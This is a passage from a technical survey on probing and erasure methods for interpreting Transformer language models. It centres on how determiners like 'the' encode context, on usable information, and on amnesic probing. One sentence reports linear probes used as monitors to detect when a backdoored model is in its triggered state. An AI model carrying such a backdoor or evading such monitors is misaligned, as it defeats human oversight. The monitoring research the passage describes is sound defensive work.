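Probes on controlled sentences avoid most of these problems. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, generated sentences with the same structure as "The lawyer questioned the judge". Only the nouns and verbs vary, so the second "the" is always the fourth word and has the same grammar around it. If a probe on that "the" can predict whether the subject is singular or plural, the information must have come from the context.

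They confirmed this with GloVe, an older method that gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Probes on GloVe vectors performed at chance except on the target word itself. As expected, probes on GPT, a 12-layer left-to-right model, performed at chance at every position before the target word.

The probes recovered the subject's number, gender and animacy from GPT almost perfectly at every position after the subject, including the second "the". Klafka and Ettinger also trained probes to identify the subject from 30 possible nouns. Accuracy on this task stayed well below 100%, but in GPT it was higher at the second "the" than anywhere else, including the subject itself. In BERT, the probes recovered number and animacy easily throughout the sentence, but their accuracy for the subject's gender was only about 75% at the other words, with chance at 50%. The patterns barely changed in longer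 sentences such as "The lawyer who was hungry found the angry and competent judge".

These results show that a determiner's vector can contain detailed information about an earlier noun, but they do not show whether this is true in the middle layers either. Klafka and Ettinger report results from probes on the last layer and similar patterns in the second-to-last layer.

Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, examined all 12 layers of BERT Base. They averaged the vectors of a sentence at each layer and trained a classifier on the average. To find out which tokens the classifier relied on, they multiplied each token's vector by the gradient of the correct answer's probability:

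$$\text{Score}(h_i^l) = \frac{\partial y^l}{\partial h_{\text{Avg}}^l}\cdot h_i^l$$

Here $y^l$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer, and $h_{\text{Avg}}^l$ is the averaged vector.

The accuracy for whether the object is singular or plural was 0.82 at layer 1, 0.86 at layers 5 to 7 and 0.83 at layer 12. The tokens that contributed most included "a", "an" and the ending "-s" when BERT's tokenizer had split it off. For the tense of the main verb, the endings "-s" and "-ed" contributed most. This is weak evidence that these tokens encode their context, because "a" already marks a singular noun and "-ed" usually marks the past.

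The ending "-s" is better evidence because it can mark either a plural noun or a present-tense verb. Nothing in its starting vector except the token's position could distinguish the two. After the first few layers, the vectors of "-s" form two clusters, one near "men" and "children" and the other near "does" and "works". BERT must have used the surrounding words to separate them.

Mohebbi and colleagues found a similar effect at conjunctions. They compared sentences such as "the glass broke and i cut myself" with versions in which the two clauses were swapped. A classifier's accuracy at detecting the swap rose from 0.55 at layer 1 to 0.71 at layer 6 and 0.76 at layer 9, then fell to 0.72 at layer 12. Swapping the clauses had a large effect on the vector of "and" or "but" and almost none on the vectors of the other words. This effect rose and fell across the layers much as the classifier's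 accuracy did. So the vectors of conjunctions in BERT gain contextual information through the middle layers, with a peak somewhat later. They may record only which clause comes first, not that the order is odd.

In the last layers in the same study, the vectors of full stops and of the marker that ends BERT's input still partly reflected their position in the sentence, while the vectors of "the" and "and" did not.

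Both studies are early and used models of little more than 100 million parameters. Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, followed different parts of speech through larger and newer models, including the left-to-right models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. They used 539 documents of 1,000 to 1,500 words and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the vectors at each layer, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which nearby vectors vary. The estimate comes from counting a vector's neighbours within some radius and then within a fraction $\tau$ of that radius:

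$$\hat d = \frac{\log(\bar k_A/\bar k_B)}{\log \tau}$$

Here $\bar k_B$ is the average number of neighbours within the larger radius and $\bar k_A$ is the average within the smaller one. If halving the radius leaves an eighth of the neighbours, the dimension is 3.

In Gemma-2-2B (26 layers), the dimension for function words peaks at layer 6 and again at layers 11 to 13, while for nouns and adjectives it peaks later. In Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers), the dimension for determiners peaks at layers 9, 15 and 19. There are only a few determiners, so most of the variation among their vectors presumably comes from context and position. The peaks are therefore consistent with determiners taking in a lot of context by the middle layers, but they don't show what that context is, and the estimate also counts neighbours that are not determiners.

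Vallisa and colleagues also checked whether tokens that are close together at one layer were already close at the first layer. In the intermediate layers of the two left-to-right models, function words kept the fewest of their first-layer neighbours, which agrees with Voita's finding that frequent tokens change more. But in ModernBERT and BigBird, which use the text on both sides of a token, function words kept the most of these neighbours.

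Vallisa and colleagues argue that the difference arises because a left-to-right model can connect a determiner with its noun only after processing the noun. This cannot explain a change in the determiner's own vector, which never receives information from the noun that follows. That change must come from the earlier text or from the model's prediction of what comes next.

Vallisa and colleagues also tested whether function words in ModernBERT and BigBird encode the topic of a text. They took 928 medical abstracts from 15 specialties and averaged the vectors of all determiners, pronouns and prepositions in each abstract. They then used a classifier to identify the specialty from this average. In the early layers, accuracy was far lower for function words than for content words, but around layer 19 it rose steeply and nearly matched the accuracy for content words. Layer 19 is well past the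 middle of BigBird, which has 24 layers. Because the test averaged many function words, a single "the" may encode much less about the topic.

### Why frequent tokens might take in so much context

One explanation is that "the" has little meaning of its own to preserve, so more of its vector can encode context. *Context-Aware Self-Attention Networks* (2019) provides some support. It describes a translation Transformer that adds context vectors to its words and learns how much weight to give them. Function words received more of this added context than content words did.

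If the vector for "the" takes in more context than a noun's vector does, lack of room in the noun's vector is probably not the reason. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) estimated how sensitive each vector in BERT Base was to small changes in each input token. The median share of that sensitivity due to the vector's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. Even at the last layer, a linear transformation matched 93% of the vectors to the correct input token in their sentence. A noun's vector can therefore take in much context and still identify the noun. Any difference between "the" and nouns may instead come from what training rewards at each position.

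In a left-to-right model, training could reward this because the word after "the" is hard to predict. It may be any of thousands of nouns or adjectives, and almost anything in the earlier text can help narrow the options. In "The keys to the old cabinet are on the", both "keys" and "on" make "table" more likely as the next word. Grammar alone narrows the options more after "cabinet" than after the final "the". Punctuation fits this explanation too, since a new sentence can begin in many ways.

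Predicting the next word cannot be the only reason. BERT is trained to restore masked words, including "the", rather than to predict the next word, yet Klafka and Ettinger could recover the subject's number and animacy from its representations of determiners. Number may help the model choose between "a" and "the", but animacy should help much less. In GPT, they could also recover information about the subject roughly as easily from the verb and the object as from the second "the". If next-word prediction were the main reason, "the" in a fixed phrase such as "on the other hand" should contain less context than "the" before an unpredictable noun. Researchers could test this at each layer.

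Circuit sharing, the third explanation from Rofin and colleagues, would account for the even spread in GPT, because the computation that tracks the subject would run at every position. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) reports a related pattern in 1,000 sentences of web text. The parts of the model that matter at a function word depend largely on the word's part of speech, while content words don't group as clearly. So the model may process different determiners in much the same way, whether or not the context it collects there is useful.

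Razzhigaev's idea that function tokens collect memory requires later tokens to read from them, and the evidence that they do is mixed. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) found that the five heads that direct the largest share of their attention to determiners are all in the first four layers, where the vector of "the" has had little opportunity to take in context. Heads in later layers can still attend to it, however. Voita's finding that frequent tokens have little influence also counts against the idea, but only weakly, because her test hides one token at one layer. If several positions contain the same information, as the positions after the subject do in GPT, hiding one may change little even when later tokens read from all of them.

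## What a probe shows when it decodes a property

Much of the evidence about determiners comes from probes, such as those that recovered the subject's number from the second "the" in Klafka and Ettinger's sentences. The strength of this evidence depends on how powerful the probe is and how well it would have done without the property.

### From vectors to an accuracy

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's vector at the last "the" in "The keys to the old cabinet are on the" encodes that the subject is plural. The researcher runs thousands of sentences with a "the" in a similar place through the model, saves the vector at that "the" after each layer, and labels each vector singular or plural according to the subject of its sentence. The researcher then trains a classifier to predict the labels from the vectors, without changing the model.

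The usual classifier is linear. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, use this one on BERT Base, which has 12 layers:

$$p(\text{singular}\mid r_{t,l})=\sigma(\theta^{\top} r_{t,l}+b)$$

The vector $r_{t,l}$ at position $t$ after layer $l$ is a list of 768 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight from $\theta$, then sums the results and a constant $b$. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the total into a probability, so a total of 2 becomes 0.88 and a total of 0 becomes 0.5. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to give the correct labels as much probability as possible.

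The researcher then tests the probe on sentences that were not in its training data. Their subjects should also be new. If "keys" occurs in both sets, the probe might detect traces of that word at "the" and just apply the label it learned for "keys". If it also succeeds with new nouns, it must be detecting something that plural subjects share.

Training a new probe for each layer shows how the amount of information it can extract changes through the model. Lasri and colleagues did this for verbs in Wikipedia sentences that they had replaced with BERT's blank marker. The marker is the same for every verb, so its starting vector contains no information about number, and the probe extracts none. The amount extracted then rises from layer to layer, and by about layer 7 almost no uncertainty about the verb's number remains. As with "the", this information can only have come from the context, and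 here it clearly reaches the vector by the middle layers.

A probe for one kind of token may not work on another. Lasri and colleagues compared the probe weights $\theta$ for nouns with those for verbs. In the first six layers the two sets pointed in roughly opposite directions, and in later layers they were mostly unrelated. A probe trained to decode grammatical number from nouns could therefore fail on "the" even if number is easy to decode there.

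### Usable information

Accuracy needs a baseline. If 70% of the subjects are singular, a probe that ignores the vector and always answers "singular" is right 70% of the time. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, propose a measure that includes the baseline. They choose a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, for example all linear probes, and define the V-information from a vector $R$ to a label $Y$ as

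$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R)$$

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[r](y)\right]$$

The second line is the uncertainty that remains when the best predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ is given the vector. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the same quantity without the vector. V-information is therefore how much the vector can reduce uncertainty for predictors in $\mathcal{V}$. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) points out that estimating it takes only two trained models, one with the input and one without.

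If half the subjects are singular and half plural, a predictor without the vector does best by giving each label a probability of 0.5, so its uncertainty is $-\log_2 0.5 = 1$ bit. If a linear probe on the vector at "the" reduces the uncertainty to 0.2 bits, it has extracted 0.8 bits. With 70% singular subjects, the uncertainty without the vector is only 0.88 bits, so a probe that reduces it to 0.2 bits has extracted 0.68 bits.

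Probes that leave the same 0.2 bits can differ in accuracy. A probe that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.87 leaves 0.2 bits and is never wrong. A probe that always gives its top label a probability of 0.97 and is wrong in 3% of cases also leaves about 0.2 bits.

The result depends on $\mathcal{V}$. Adding predictors to the set never increases the remaining uncertainty. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information, which Voita and colleagues estimated with clusters. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with intercepted encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would reveal the plans, but close to zero V-information for a reader who cannot break the code.

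Decoding the messages therefore raises their V-information. This cannot happen with mutual information because of the data processing inequality, which for any function $t$ states that

$$I(t(X);Y)\le I(X;Y)$$

*Data Checklist* (2024) explains why the two do not conflict: the computation creates no new information, but makes existing information easier to use.

A curve that rises with depth can therefore mean either that attention brought in new information or that the layers made existing information easier to read. The same two explanations apply to the recovery of word identity in Voita's masked model.

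### Probes that learn the task themselves

A powerful probe with enough training data might learn the property on its own, using the vector only to identify the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe could do this way. They studied parts of speech in ELMo, a recurrent network that predates BERT. Their control task works like Li and Subramani's check for memorization. Each word in the vocabulary is randomly assigned one of 45 tags and keeps it in every sentence.

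| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes' accuracies on the real tags are almost identical, but the large neural probe can memorize nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo has learned parts of speech. Making the probe much smaller reduced this memorization more reliably than dropout, a common way to limit overfitting by switching off random units during training.

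Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe is slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity is higher there (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there. The probe reached 96.3% even on a version of the network with untrained recurrent layers, so its accuracy here is weak evidence of what the model has learned from context.

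Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for weak probes. If the aim is to find out how much information a vector $R$ contains about a property $T$, any probe $q$ gives a lower bound:

$$I(T;R)\ \ge\ H(T)-H_q(T\mid R)$$

A better probe gives a bound closer to the true value, so on this view a researcher should always use the best probe available. Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a vector that encodes the property. They also object to penalizing memorization, since knowing a language involves memorizing many words.

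Another objection is that the vector itself may help with the random task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48% on randomly assigned tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggest the opposite. A vector from which the word is easy to read raises both scores, as with Li and Subramani's lexemes, which contradicts the control task's assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels.

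*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces the choice of a probe size with a measure of both the probe's errors and its complexity. A property that takes a complicated probe to extract scores lower than one that a simple probe can extract. Using Hewitt and Liang's data and one of their low-selectivity probes, the paper argues that researchers who use this measure do not need to tune the probe by hand.

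The original control task is useless for determiners because every "the" would get the same random tag, so the probe would only have to give one answer. A probe at "the" could instead use shortcuts such as the word's position in the sentence or the identity of the subject, which Klafka and Ettinger could partly recover there. A suitable control would give each subject noun a random label and test whether a probe at "the" can learn those labels.

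*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a state from a chain of reasoning steps will work when patched into another run. States from earlier in the chain work more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. To test for this, one of the study's controls shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes outperformed this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random state that works above a random state that doesn't.

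The objection that a probe may have memorized its labels does not always hold. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained control probes on shuffled labels for models that track whether a running count is odd or even. The controls' accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%, so memorization does not explain the gap.

### Information that is always present

Pimentel and colleagues also question whether it makes sense to ask if a property is in the vectors at all. They assume that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences or positions. Its computation can then, in principle, run backwards from the vectors to the sentence $S$, and the data processing inequality applies in both directions:

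$$I(T;S)\ \ge\ I(T;\text{BERT}(S))\ \ge\ I(T;\text{BERT}^{-1}(\text{BERT}(S)))\ =\ I(T;S)$$

The first and last terms are the same, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about $T$ as the sentence does. Under the same assumption, each vector alone also determines the whole sentence, so a perfect probe at "the" in BERT would recover the subject's number as reliably as a reader of the full sentence could. According to Pimentel and colleagues, we would learn something about the language from such a probe but nothing about the representation.

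The argument ignores the limited precision of a computer's numbers, but its assumption is mild, and Nikolaou and colleagues later proved a counterpart for left-to-right models. The open question is how easily a realistic predictor can extract the property. Pimentel and colleagues asked for a rigorous definition of this ease of extraction and said that nobody had tried to provide one, with the possible exception of Xu and colleagues.

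Pimentel and colleagues trained strong neural probes on multilingual BERT and on fastText, which, like GloVe, ignores context. For English parts of speech, the probes reduced the uncertainty from 3.61 bits to 0.23 with BERT and 0.39 with fastText, a gain of only 0.16 bits from context. For the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, the gain was 0.55 of 4.48 bits. In six of the eleven languages, BERT did no better than fastText on parts of speech, and usually slightly worse. The worse results can't reflect the true amounts of information, because BERT's vector also determines the word and so contains at least as much information as fastText's. Pimentel and colleagues attribute these results to limited training data, which means that even their strongest probes partly measured how easy the information was to extract.

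This comparison is simpler at the word "the". A fixed vector for "the", like GloVe in Klafka and Ettinger's test, leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about a balanced singular/plural label, so any information about the label that a probe extracts from the model's vector counts as a gain.

### Properties the training task never needs

A property can be easy to extract even if the model had no reason to learn it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the answer. A probe recovered tense from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, where chance is 50%, and from the same network trained on an equal amount of unrestricted data with 82.9% accuracy. Restricting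 the data to singular subjects or singular objects made equally little difference. The words that reveal the property did not overlap between the probe's training and test data, so the probe could not have succeeded by memorizing them.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy for tense in the same network fell to 63.1% with restricted data and 63.8% with unrestricted data. Both figures are still above chance and still about the same. Imperfect filtering may explain part of this, since the automatic tense labels agreed with an existing benchmark only 89% of the time, and some other tenses may have remained in the restricted data.

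Ravichander and colleagues avoided that problem with a synthetic task in which networks had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, "a" or "b". They inserted a "c", which was irrelevant to the task, into half of the strings at random. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well when the network had smaller vectors. Networks with spare capacity apparently keep some information that the task does not require.

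These models were recurrent networks and simple sums of word vectors, not Transformers. A language model also differs from them because predicting text requires many properties somewhere in the text. For example, tracking whether the subject is singular or plural helps the model predict the verb. But because the same circuits run at every token, the model could still hold a useless copy of that information at a particular "the".

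A probe can work as a monitor whether or not the model uses the information the probe decodes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes linear probes that detected when a model with a planted backdoor was in its triggered state, with an AUROC above 99%. When the goal is to understand how a model works, the survey treats probes as a way to find hypotheses that interventions can then test.

### Decodability as a condition for use

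Lasri and colleagues call extractability "a necessary, but not sufficient, condition" for a model to use a property. It is necessary because later layers can use the subject's number from the vector at "the" only by computing something from that vector that varies with number. By the data processing inequality, they cannot do this if the vector contains no information about number. Extractability is not sufficient because later layers may ignore what the vector contains, as the networks could ignore the "c".

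However, the inequality concerns mutual information, so it applies only to an unrestricted probe. Such a probe almost always succeeds in principle, as Pimentel and colleagues argue, so the condition rules out almost nothing. A linear probe fails much more often, but its failure does not prove that the model can't use the property.

A small example shows why. Suppose two numbers in the vector, $a$ and $b$, are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and the subject is plural exactly when they are equal. Neither number alone is any guide to the answer, and every weighted sum of the two has the same average, zero, for plural and singular subjects. The best logistic probe therefore gives every sentence a probability of 0.5 and extracts 0 bits. A feed-forward step needs only two hidden units to compute

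$$\max(0,\,a+b)+\max(0,\,-a-b)=|a+b|$$

which is 2 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones. A linear probe on this result extracts the full 1 bit. The model could therefore use the number at a layer where the linear probe finds nothing.

Linear probes are still useful because an attention head, apart from normalization, copies a linear function of the vector it reads. A linear probe therefore tests roughly whether another position could obtain the property directly in a single attention step. But the head could also copy both $a$ and $b$, and the feed-forward step at the receiving position could combine them.

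Researchers can run a nonlinear probe alongside the linear one, as Li and Subramani did when they found word identity that their linear probe had missed. But in *Refit the Probe*, one of the weaker linear results was 0.560, and a probe with a hidden layer scored only 0.525, so the linear probe's limits probably don't explain that weak result.

Even when a probe succeeds, the model may read the property from somewhere else in the vector. Lasri and colleagues call an encoding "spurious" if the probe finds it but the model does not use it. To find the encodings that the model does use, they erase encodings and check whether the model's predictions change.

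### Measuring which parts of the text help

V-information can also measure how useful the text itself is, without any probe on the model's vectors. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, trained models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on Wikipedia articles. Some models saw an extra 512 tokens of earlier text, some did not, and others saw an altered version of it, for example with the words shuffled. The share of the benefit that an alteration destroys is

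$$\mathcal{A}=\frac{L_{\text{altered}}-L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}}-L_{\text{full}}}$$

where each $L$ is the prediction loss of a model trained on that kind of context. If the loss is 4.00 without the extra text, 3.90 with it and 3.94 with the altered version, the alteration has removed 40% of the usable information.

When the model predicted the first 256 tokens after the altered text, shuffling all the words in that text removed 41% of the information it provided. Shuffling words only within groups of three removed 14%, even though this can turn "man bites dog" into "dog bites man". Replacing the text with an earlier passage from the same article removed 55%, so the extra text does more than indicate the topic. Keeping only the nouns removed less than 15%, and deleting function words had very little effect. The total being divided here is small, since extending the context from 256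 to 768 tokens reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only about 4%.

O'Connor and Andreas trained a new model for each alteration, since an existing model might do badly on shuffled text only because it had never seen any. Their results therefore show what such a model can learn to do with a given text, but not what a model trained on ordinary text relies on, or at which positions and layers it holds the information.

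Even if distant function words are dispensable in the text, their vectors may not be. A model trained without those words has to keep any useful context at other positions, such as the nouns, but a model trained on ordinary text could keep some of it at "the" and read it from there.

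## Testing use by erasing a property

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method for testing whether a model uses a property. An experimenter removes the property from a representation, lets the model continue from the altered vector, and checks whether the output gets worse. For example, if a model uses the subject's grammatical number to choose a verb, it should choose verbs less accurately once that number is removed from its vectors.

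### Projecting out a probe's direction

A linear probe's answer depends only on how far a vector $r$ extends in the direction of the probe's weights $\theta$. Subtracting that part of the vector leaves the probe with nothing to read:

$$P = I - \frac{\theta\theta^{\top}}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}, \qquad r' = P\,r$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Suppose vectors have only two numbers, the probe's direction is $(1,1)$ and the vector is $(3,1)$. Then $\theta^{\top}r = 3+1 = 4$ and $\lVert\theta\rVert^2 = 2$, so the projection subtracts $\frac{4}{2}(1,1) = (2,2)$ and leaves $(1,-1)$. The probe's weighted sum is now $1-1=0$. The projection makes this sum zero for every vector, so the probe gives the same answer for every sentence. The vectors with a sum of zero form the probe's null space, hence the name null-space projection.

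One projection is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the property in another direction. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) therefore repeat the procedure in *Null It Out*. They train a probe, project out its direction, and train another probe on the result, until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. For a property with two values, each round removes one dimension. In the example with two numbers, a second round would leave nothing, but BERT Base's 768-number vectors can lose dozens of dimensions and still keep most of them.

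Removing that many directions could harm a model regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also remove the same number of random directions. If that does as much harm, the test gives no evidence that the model uses the property. In a second control, they append the correct label to the erased vector and retrain the output step. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the drop in accuracy. The erasure may still have removed other information, since the label could help compensate for that too.

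They applied the test to the last layer of BERT Base, at positions where a blank marker had replaced the word:

| Property erased | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After random removal | After erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 84.4% (31.8%) | 240 | 57.0% | 54.6% | 33.3% |
| Named-entity type | 90.7% (86.1%) | 95 | 57.7% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
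| Start of a phrase | 85.5% (59.3%) | 35 | 57.7% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Grammatical relation | 71.2% (11.4%) | 820 | 57.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

BERT's last step evidently uses part of speech. It makes little use of phrase boundaries, although a probe decodes them about as accurately as part of speech, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have processed them. The result for grammatical relations is uninformative because both the erasure and the random control removed everything. The count of 820 directions, which includes one per label in every round, exceeds the 768 numbers in the vector.

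Erasing part of speech lowers accuracy much more for some kinds of words than for others. When the missing word was a determiner, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6%, while random removal left it at 83.5%. For nouns it fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. This is likely because English has few determiners, so knowing that the missing word is one leaves few candidates, while a missing noun could be any of thousands. After the erasure, BERT predicted "final" in place of "a" and "say" in place of "of".

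BERT must have gotten from the context the information that a determiner belongs at the blank, and it uses that information for its prediction there. The experiment does not test whether BERT uses information from determiners when it processes other tokens.

Elazar and colleagues also erased part of speech at earlier layers and then ran the remaining layers of BERT. For masked words, the erasure did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes decode part of speech accurately only towards the last layers. The layer where a property is easiest to decode is therefore not always the layer where erasing it does the most harm.

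### Subject-verb agreement in BERT

Almost any damage to a vector can make word prediction less accurate, so a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. Lasri and colleagues chose a narrower task that a model can solve only with information about grammatical number. They took the sentences with blanked-out verbs from their probing experiment and compared the probabilities that BERT gives to the verb's singular and plural forms. When "are" is blanked out of "The keys to the old cabinet are on the table", BERT succeeds if it gives "are" a higher probability than "is".

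They trained separate series of probes on nouns, on visible verbs and on masked verbs, plus one on a mixture, because BERT might encode number differently in each. They then erased number at one layer, either at the subject noun or at the blank, and let the remaining layers run. These are the losses in accuracy, in percentage points, when the probes came from the same kind of token as the erased vector (layer 0 is the starting vector):

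| Layer (of 12) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased at the subject noun | 32 | 27 | 28 | 22 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Erased at the blank | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 29 | 33 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by at most 1 point, except at layer 0, where it fell by 6 points at the noun and 3 at the blank. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) used sentences from the same dataset. In those sentences, 70% of subjects were singular, and BERT chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time. Always choosing the singular would lower its accuracy by about 29 points. If Lasri's sentences are similar, the largest losses in the table mean that BERT could no longer use the subject's number at all.

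Erasing grammatical number at the noun has no effect after layer 8, so by then the information must already have reached other positions. Erasing it at the blank has an effect only from layer 9 onward. A linear probe can read the number at the blank almost perfectly by layer 7, but erasing it there at that layer has no effect because later layers can still get it from elsewhere in the sentence. An erasure with no effect therefore does not show that the model does not use the property.

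Separate probes for nouns and verbs were needed. Erasing the noun's number with directions learned from verbs did not hurt agreement, and neither did erasing the number at the blank with directions learned from nouns. Directions learned from a mixture of the two had an effect at the noun but little at the blank. Lasri and colleagues conclude that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number and keeps it in separate subspaces (sets of directions) for nouns and verbs. The failed erasures also serve as a control, because they removed directions that encode number for another kind of token without hurting agreement.

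Lasri and colleagues place the transfer from noun to verb between layers 3 and 8. The table supports the upper limit better than the lower one. Erasure at the noun reduces performance about as much at layer 5 (29 points) as at layer 2, so there is little sign before layer 6 that the verb no longer depends on the noun. They also say that the exact layers are difficult to identify from erasure alone.

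To trace how the noun's number reaches the verb, they set attention weights to zero over ranges of layers. Cutting attention in a single layer had almost no effect. When they stopped only the blank from attending to the subject noun, accuracy fell by at most about 10 points, and cutting layers 6 to 10 alone caused nearly all of that loss. When they stopped every token from attending to the noun, accuracy fell by up to 40 points, with the largest effect for layers 2 to 8. They infer that most of the number information reaches the verb through other tokens.

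The experiment shows that indirect routes can carry the number in most sentences. It does not measure how much they normally carry, because they may compensate when the direct route is cut. Busigin and Pinter found such compensation among the middle pieces of long words. Some of the 40-point drop may also come from general damage, since a model that always chose the singular would lose fewer points, and the second cut also stops the noun from attending to itself.

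### What the agreement study implies for determiners

Determiners could be among the tokens that pass the number along. Klafka and Ettinger's probes recovered the subject's number from a later "the", and in Lasri's experiment some tokens other than the noun and the verb must carry it, but the attention cuts do not show which ones. In "The keys to the old cabinet are on the table", they could be "The", "to", "the", "old", "cabinet", a word after the verb, or the special markers BERT adds at the beginning and end of its input. A left-to-right model could not use the first "The" this way, because "keys" comes after it. Lasri and colleagues mention determiners only as a possible clue to the verb's number, as the plural "these" would be, and conclude that the noun is the main source.

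A direct test would train probes to detect grammatical number in the model's representations of determiners, erase that information there, and check whether the model makes more agreement errors. Since the representations of "to", "old" and "cabinet" may carry the same information, the experimenter would have to erase it at several positions at once and compare the results with and without erasing it at the determiners.

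### Incomplete erasure and collateral damage

Null-space projection removes only information that a linear probe can detect. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of it to the GloVe vectors of words with a male or female bias. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. A Transformer's feed-forward steps might also recover such information. *Shielded Representations* (2023) addresses this limit by using a neural probe's gradients to choose what to remove.

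Erasure can also remove too much, because the probe that guides it may rely on a correlated feature. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that this can happen even when the property's own features would give perfect accuracy. The proof concerns probes that maximize the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training example.

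For example, suppose the first coordinate of a vector encodes whether the subject is plural, with positive values for plural, and the second encodes another property, such as whether the subject is animate. The plural training vectors are $(1,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, and the singular ones are $(-1,-1)$ and $(-3,1)$. A probe that uses only the first coordinate classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe with direction $(1,1)$ also does so, with a margin of $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$, so training favors it. The second coordinate gives no information about plurality on its own, but including it increases the margin because it has the same sign as the first coordinate in the two examples nearest the first probe's boundary.

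Projecting out $(1,1)$ then damages the second coordinate, which encodes animacy. The vector $(3,1)$ becomes $(1,-1)$, as before, so an animate subject now looks inanimate. A model that uses only animacy would change its answer, although it never used the subject's number. The training vectors $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both become $(0,0)$ and lose their animacy information. The other two become $(2,-2)$ and $(-2,2)$. A new probe can still tell plural from singular using these two, so the procedure continues and removes the only direction left.

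Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in practice. They trained a classifier to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, using examples of which either all or none contained a negation word such as "never", so the classifier had no reason to use negation. They then erased negation from its vectors, using probes trained on data in which negation and contradiction were correlated to different degrees. Whenever there was any correlation, the classifier ended up guessing at random. In two similar experiments on tweets, accuracy fell below 60%. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that these classifiers used the erased property.

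Stopping early doesn't reliably prevent this. In a synthetic task where the two labels agreed in 80% of examples, Kumar and colleagues found that by the round where accuracy began to fall, changing the irrelevant property in the text shifted the classifier's output probability by about 25%, a larger shift than before the erasure. The projection had mixed the property into features that the classifier used.

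Removing random directions is a poor control for this problem because they are unlikely to coincide with the directions of a correlated property. Lasri's study is less exposed to the problem than Elazar's because its task compares two forms of the same verb that differ only in number, so damage to animacy or topic should matter less. Correlated cues to number are still a concern, since the subject's number may correlate with that of a nearby noun in the training sentences, and the probes could have picked up both.

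### Closed-form linear erasure

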